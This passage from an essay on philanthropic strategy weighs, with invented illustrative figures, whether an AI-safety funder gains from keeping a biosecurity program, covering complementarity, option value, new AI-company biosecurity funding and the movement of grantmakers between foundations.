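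## Which argument better supports which program

The complementarity argument matters while AI remains a funder's priority, and the option value argument matters mostly if another cause overtakes AI. A funder can't know which will happen, so it can count both arguments as long as it weights each by how likely it is to matter.

### One calculation for both reasons

For a biosecurity program, the combined formula is

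net gain = (1 − p) × joint surplus + p × (G − R) − holding cost

As before, p is the chance that biosecurity becomes the priority, and G − R is what the funder gains by having a team ready instead of rebuilding one. The earlier examples used a p of 0.2, a holding cost of 3, a joint surplus of 8 and a G − R of 25. If we put these on one scale, complementarity is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and the option is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5. Subtracting the holding cost leaves a net gain of 8.4. Either benefit alone would justify keeping the program, since each exceeds the holding cost.

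The figures are invented, so the total matters less than how it changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Complementarity | Option value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 6.4 | 5 | 8.4 |
| p is 0.05 | 7.6 | 1.25 | 5.85 |
| Outside advisers can supply 6 of the 8 units | 1.6 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Rebuilding takes two years instead of five | 6.4 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Outside advisers and two-year rebuilding | 1.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
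| All three changes | 1.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

If p is only 5%, complementarity covers the holding cost of 3 but option value doesn't. If outside advisers can supply 6 of the 8 units, closing the program would lose only the other 2, and the funder would have to rely on option value. In the fifth row, neither reason covers the cost alone but the two together just do, so a funder that considered each reason only separately would close a program worth keeping.

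The table leaves out fees for outside advice and the time the AI team would spend finding advisers, so the program is worth a little more than the third, fifth and sixth rows suggest.

The two futures can also overlap, because AI might make biosecurity the priority. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the best AI models now outscore every human expert SecureBio has tested, even in the experts' own specialties. If such models led to a series of attempted attacks, a funder might put biosecurity first and still need people who understand both fields. If half of the possible switches were like this, the funder would get the joint surplus 90% of the time instead of 80%, and the net gain would rise from 8.4 to 9.2.

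A funder with several programs can't just repeat the calculation for each and add up the results. In *Non‐additivity in portfolios of exploration activities*, a study of biotechnology alliances, Vassolo, Anand and Folta (2004) point out that a firm's exploratory investments can interact, for example when their outcomes are correlated. A funder's programs interact more simply, because only one cause can be the top priority. If there is a 20% chance that another cause will overtake AI, the chances for biosecurity, farm animal welfare and every other cause must add up to 20%.

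### The two reasons call for different teams

The net gain of 8.4 depends on one team providing the full joint surplus while also being fully ready for a change of priorities, which is probably too optimistic.

To get the most from complementarity, a funder would put its biologists close to the AI team, where they would read AI proposals every week and spend most of their own budget on work such as tests of AI models and misuse classifiers. To get the most option value, it would want a broader team that also follows natural pandemics and mirror bacteria, and knows people who have no interest in AI. That team would need enough independence from the AI program to tell senior leaders that AI no longer deserves most of the money, because a biologist whose manager runs the program would find that awkward to say.

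*Economies of Scope, Resource Relatedness, and the Dynamics of Corporate Diversification* (Sakhartov, 2016) models a similar choice for companies. A company can use the same knowledge in two businesses at once, but it has to take limited capacity, such as a factory, away from one business to use it in another. A funder can likewise use a program officer's knowledge in two programs at once, but it has to divide the officer's time between them.

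In Sakhartov's model, sharing resources works best between closely related businesses, while being able to move them later is worth less if the two businesses tend to do well or badly together. Testing AI models for biological dangers is closely related to the rest of AI safety, so the two can share a lot. But if AI progress stalled, both would become less urgent, and a team that knew only about these tests would be a much less useful reserve than specialists in respirators or mirror bacteria.

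The model also predicts that when moving resources is very easy, companies tend to put everything into whichever business is doing better. Companies that benefit only from moving resources are therefore most likely to keep two businesses if the two are moderately related. Likewise, if biosecurity staff could switch to AI and back within a week, a funder could move them all to AI now and move them back when needed. Keeping a separate team in reserve makes sense only if switching is slow. Nobody seems to have tested the model on philanthropic funders, but this part of its logic should apply to them.

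The next table compares several ways to organize the same biosecurity team, again with invented numbers, a p of 0.2 and a holding cost of 3.

| Design | Joint surplus | G − R | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict between the two aims | 8 | 25 | 8.4 |
| Everyone works closely with the AI team | 8 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Everyone works broadly and independently | 2 | 25 | 3.6 |
| One or two people join the AI team and the rest work broadly | 6 | 22 | 6.2 |

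If the whole team has to work the same way, the funder should keep it focused on AI when p is below about 0.23 and make it broad when p is higher. The mixed design does better than either, but only because of the assumption that the first biologist or two can give the AI team most of the help it needs. That seems reasonable, since Karnofsky expected the benefit of extra staff on a cause to fall quickly.

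A mixed design can still fail if managers have the wrong incentives. Levinthal and Wu (2024), in *Corporate Strategy*, argue that a company's structure and its measures of success can keep managers from seeing the best use of a resource. The managers of a car assembly line can look at inventory and profit margins to decide which model to build next. A funder has no such figures to show whether a biologist would do more good spending an afternoon on respirators or on an AI proposal. If senior leaders judge the biosecurity team only by its own grants, its managers have little reason to lend the biologist. The leaders could fix this by also crediting the team for AI grants that it improved.

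The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may be an exception to the conflict between the two designs. It has put biosecurity inside its AI Resilience program, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba nevertheless favors defenses that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. A program organized around AI can therefore choose broad defenses, but it is less clear that its staff would notice a danger unrelated to AI or recommend spending less on AI.

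### Five kinds of grantmaking

A single program can contain work that fits either argument, so the ratings below are for kinds of grants rather than whole programs. They are judgments based on the record so far, not measurements.

| Kind of grant | Help to AI grants now | Value of being ready if priorities change | Better reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-biology evaluations | High | Low, unless AI causes the change | Complementarity |
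| Protective equipment | Low | High | Option value |
| AI forecasting panels | Moderate | Low | Complementarity |
| General forecasting platforms | Low | Low | Neither |
| Cross-field policy fellowships | Moderate | Moderate | Both |

AI-biology evaluations go out of date quickly. A benchmark that was difficult in 2025 may show little about a model released in 2028, so a funder can't save up tests for later. The skill of designing them lasts longer, and people who have it would be extremely valuable if AI made biology the main danger.

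The option value argument applies most clearly to protective equipment. A funder that waited for an emergency would first have to find someone who could run a stockpile, and would then be looking for respirators at the same time as everyone else. But the option value comes mainly from knowing the manufacturers and capable organizations, not from owning a large stockpile.

Complementarity is the better argument for AI forecasting panels, because a panel is useful when its questions bear on a grant the AI team is considering. A funder could assemble another panel for a new cause fairly quickly, so there is little reason to keep one in reserve.

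Option value is a weak argument for funding general forecasting platforms, even though people can use them to ask about any subject. A funder whose priorities changed could pay an existing platform to run a tournament on the new cause, so it gains little by supporting platforms in advance. This doesn't hold if the platforms would close without its money. Coefficient Giving's decision to close its Forecasting Fund but keep making its key forecasting grants fits this reasoning.

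Policy fellowships do reasonably well on both counts because former fellows keep their contacts and their knowledge of government when they change subjects. Fellowship organizations can change subjects too. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists $6.53 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, partly for biosecurity fellowships. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the council a grant in August 2026 to create AI safety training for national security professionals, including time at AI companies. The council's experience with fellowships became useful for AI, but Open Philanthropy didn't need to keep a biosecurity program for this to happen, because a different funder paid for the new work.

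### New money for AI-related biosecurity

OpenAI is one of several new funders in this area. Their money affects the value of an existing biosecurity program because they may now do part of its work.

In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in AI Resilience grants, which cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and young people. The foundation has since given SecureBio $17.2 million for a system that tests wastewater and nasal swabs for new pathogens. The system reads the genetic material in a sample, so researchers don't have to know in advance which virus to look for. SecureBio wants to get usable results three days after collecting a sample, down from fourteen.

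Coefficient Giving and others had paid for earlier work on the system, which the OpenAI Foundation is now expanding. That weakens the case for keeping a program in reserve, since the project could grow without Coefficient Giving changing its priorities. But the OpenAI Foundation would have had less to expand without that earlier support.

In October, the British government announced a larger effort, the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to strengthen defenses against biological threats. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million more, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies will contribute computing credits, access to models and technical help rather than cash. The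 announcement didn't name a director, site or start date, or specify the period over which the government would spend its £100 million.

AI companies have other programs of this kind. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers developers of biological defenses sponsored access to a specialized model. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that DeepMind has formed more than 15 partnerships for similar purposes. The AI Safety Fund has granted more than $5 million to 11 groups, some of it for biosecurity work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

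For an established funder, this money has mixed effects. If others pay for the best detection projects, the funder's next dollar on detection does less good, which raises the holding cost of its program. Biosecurity also becomes less likely to overtake AI as the best use of its money, so p falls. Rebuilding a team should get easier too, because more people will have worked in the field.

The effects will be much weaker for dangers that the newcomers neglect. The AI Biosecurity Lab will start with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, not with testing AI models, so an AI funder can't yet rely on it for advice on such tests. The Cabinet Office also intends the lab to receive philanthropic money. A funder would want a biologist's opinion before contributing, which makes an in-house specialist more useful.

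### Does the expertise have to be in house?

The Hewlett Foundation, a large American philanthropy, has begun to fund AI-related biosecurity, apparently without a long-standing biosecurity program. In July 2026 it announced a plan to spend $100 million over five years on the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). The announcement mentions earlier work on cybersecurity, nuclear security and conflict resolution, but none on biosecurity.

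In September the Hewlett Foundation gave a University of Virginia team $3.4 million to study how well AI benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the team will recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory instructions with either an AI model or a web search. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will then try to carry out the instructions in a laboratory, using harmless organisms and standard cells, without knowing which group wrote them.

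This design separates two causes of failure that the Active Site trial combined. A beginner in that trial could fail because of a bad plan or poor technique, and Rodriguez and colleagues had to search the notebooks to tell which. In the new study, professionals will do the laboratory work, so most failures should come from the instructions. The Virginia team will also test whether it can remove dangerous knowledge from an AI model without making the model less useful.

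The university and Signature Science supply the biology expertise, so a funder seems able to support a sophisticated AI-biology study without its own biosecurity team. But the study has no results yet, and Hewlett may have consulted biologists it didn't name.

OpenAI's grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative is similar evidence on a much smaller scale. The nonprofit will examine whether the law allows AI developers and biosecurity experts in different countries to share information about biological risks from AI, and will then design a basic system for doing so. Hayley Severance, who works on biological policy at the nonprofit, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* that sharing is also difficult between laboratories. OpenAI chose 14 projects from more than 400 applications and will divide $1 million among them, plus up to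 $1 million in credits for using its models. Each project will get an average of about $71,000 in cash for six months of work.

But the Nuclear Threat Initiative is well known, and OpenAI didn't need private contacts to find it. An open call works less well for someone with a good idea and no organization, whom a specialist might notice early. A call that draws 400 applications also takes a lot of staff time, and somebody still has to recognize the good proposals.

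A funder could avoid that work by giving its biosecurity money to a specialist group that makes the grants. Coefficient Giving has a similar arrangement with GiveWell on a large scale. But Berger doubts that moving grantmakers from a funder's payroll to a grantee's makes philanthropy much more efficient, since somebody still has to do the work. The AI team would also lose its everyday access to the biologists.

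Conflicts of interest may be the best reason to keep some expertise in house. SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models, and the OpenAI Foundation now pays for its detection work. SecureBio says that its evaluation and detection teams have separate leaders and budgets, that the money can fund only detection, and that the grant doesn't limit what its staff may publish. These precautions are good, but the foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI worth $130 billion in late 2025, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and SecureBio may want another grant. As AI companies and their foundations fund more of the field, an AI safety funder will have more trouble finding outside biologists without such ties. Its own biologists wouldn't be fully neutral either, given Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, but they wouldn't depend on OpenAI for their next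 grant.

One or two biologists could provide most of this protection. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists a team of 11, including a managing director, program officers and researchers. The AI program's need for advice can't justify a team of that size, so most of the team has to be justified by the good its own grants do and by option value.

### When grantmakers change employers

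A funder can also gain expertise by hiring someone from another funder. The OpenAI Foundation did this when it chose Jacob Trefethen to run its work on life sciences and curing diseases. He had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, according to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*.

Trefethen's new program started quickly. The foundation announced his appointment in March 2026 and its first $100 million in life sciences grants in April. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, including data on how the body absorbs drugs and records from failed drug programs. If a new program with an experienced leader can announce $225 million in grants in about six months, five years is far too long an estimate for rebuilding one.

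Biosecurity might take longer. The life sciences have thousands of established laboratories to fund, but the field that studies the worst biological risks is tiny. Trefethen's case also shows only that general grantmaking skill can move between funders. He isn't an example of a biosecurity specialist who became useful for AI risk, because his earlier grants supported projects such as a strep A vaccine, and his new job doesn't include biosecurity, which belongs to Zaremba's program.

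Hewlett announced $10 million in exploratory grants for its new initiative in February, before committing to the full program in July. Eli Sugarman, who used to direct the foundation's ten-year cybersecurity program, is leading the first phase. Other funders that have closed a program may also be able to call on the person who ran it. This might not work as well for biology, where that person could fall behind after a few years away from the field.

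Levinthal and Wu offer a way to decide where an experienced grantmaker should work. They compare what a person contributes in their present job with what they would contribute elsewhere in the organization or at another one, minus what would be lost in moving. Suppose a biosecurity grantmaker does 60 units of good a year. In the same funder's AI program they would do 90, minus 20 while they learned the job, leaving 70. At another AI funder they would do 95, minus 20 for learning the job and 10 for arranging the move and getting to know new colleagues, leaving 65, so the internal move is best.

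Levinthal and Wu expect this result often, because people build working relationships and learn how their own organization operates. This supports reassigning biosecurity staff instead of dismissing them if a funder decides to specialize in AI. Trefethen may be a case where the outside move was better, since he now has a new foundation's very large budget.

A philanthropic funder should count good done elsewhere as much as its own, unlike a company, which loses whatever a former employee does for a rival. If Trefethen's grants at the OpenAI Foundation save more lives than his grants at Coefficient Giving would have, his departure was a gain overall. A funder should also count what other organizations lose when it hires their staff. If it closed its biosecurity program and later rebuilt it by recruiting people from SecureBio or the AI Biosecurity Lab, it would recover quickly, but in a field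 this small, those organizations would lose much of what it gained.
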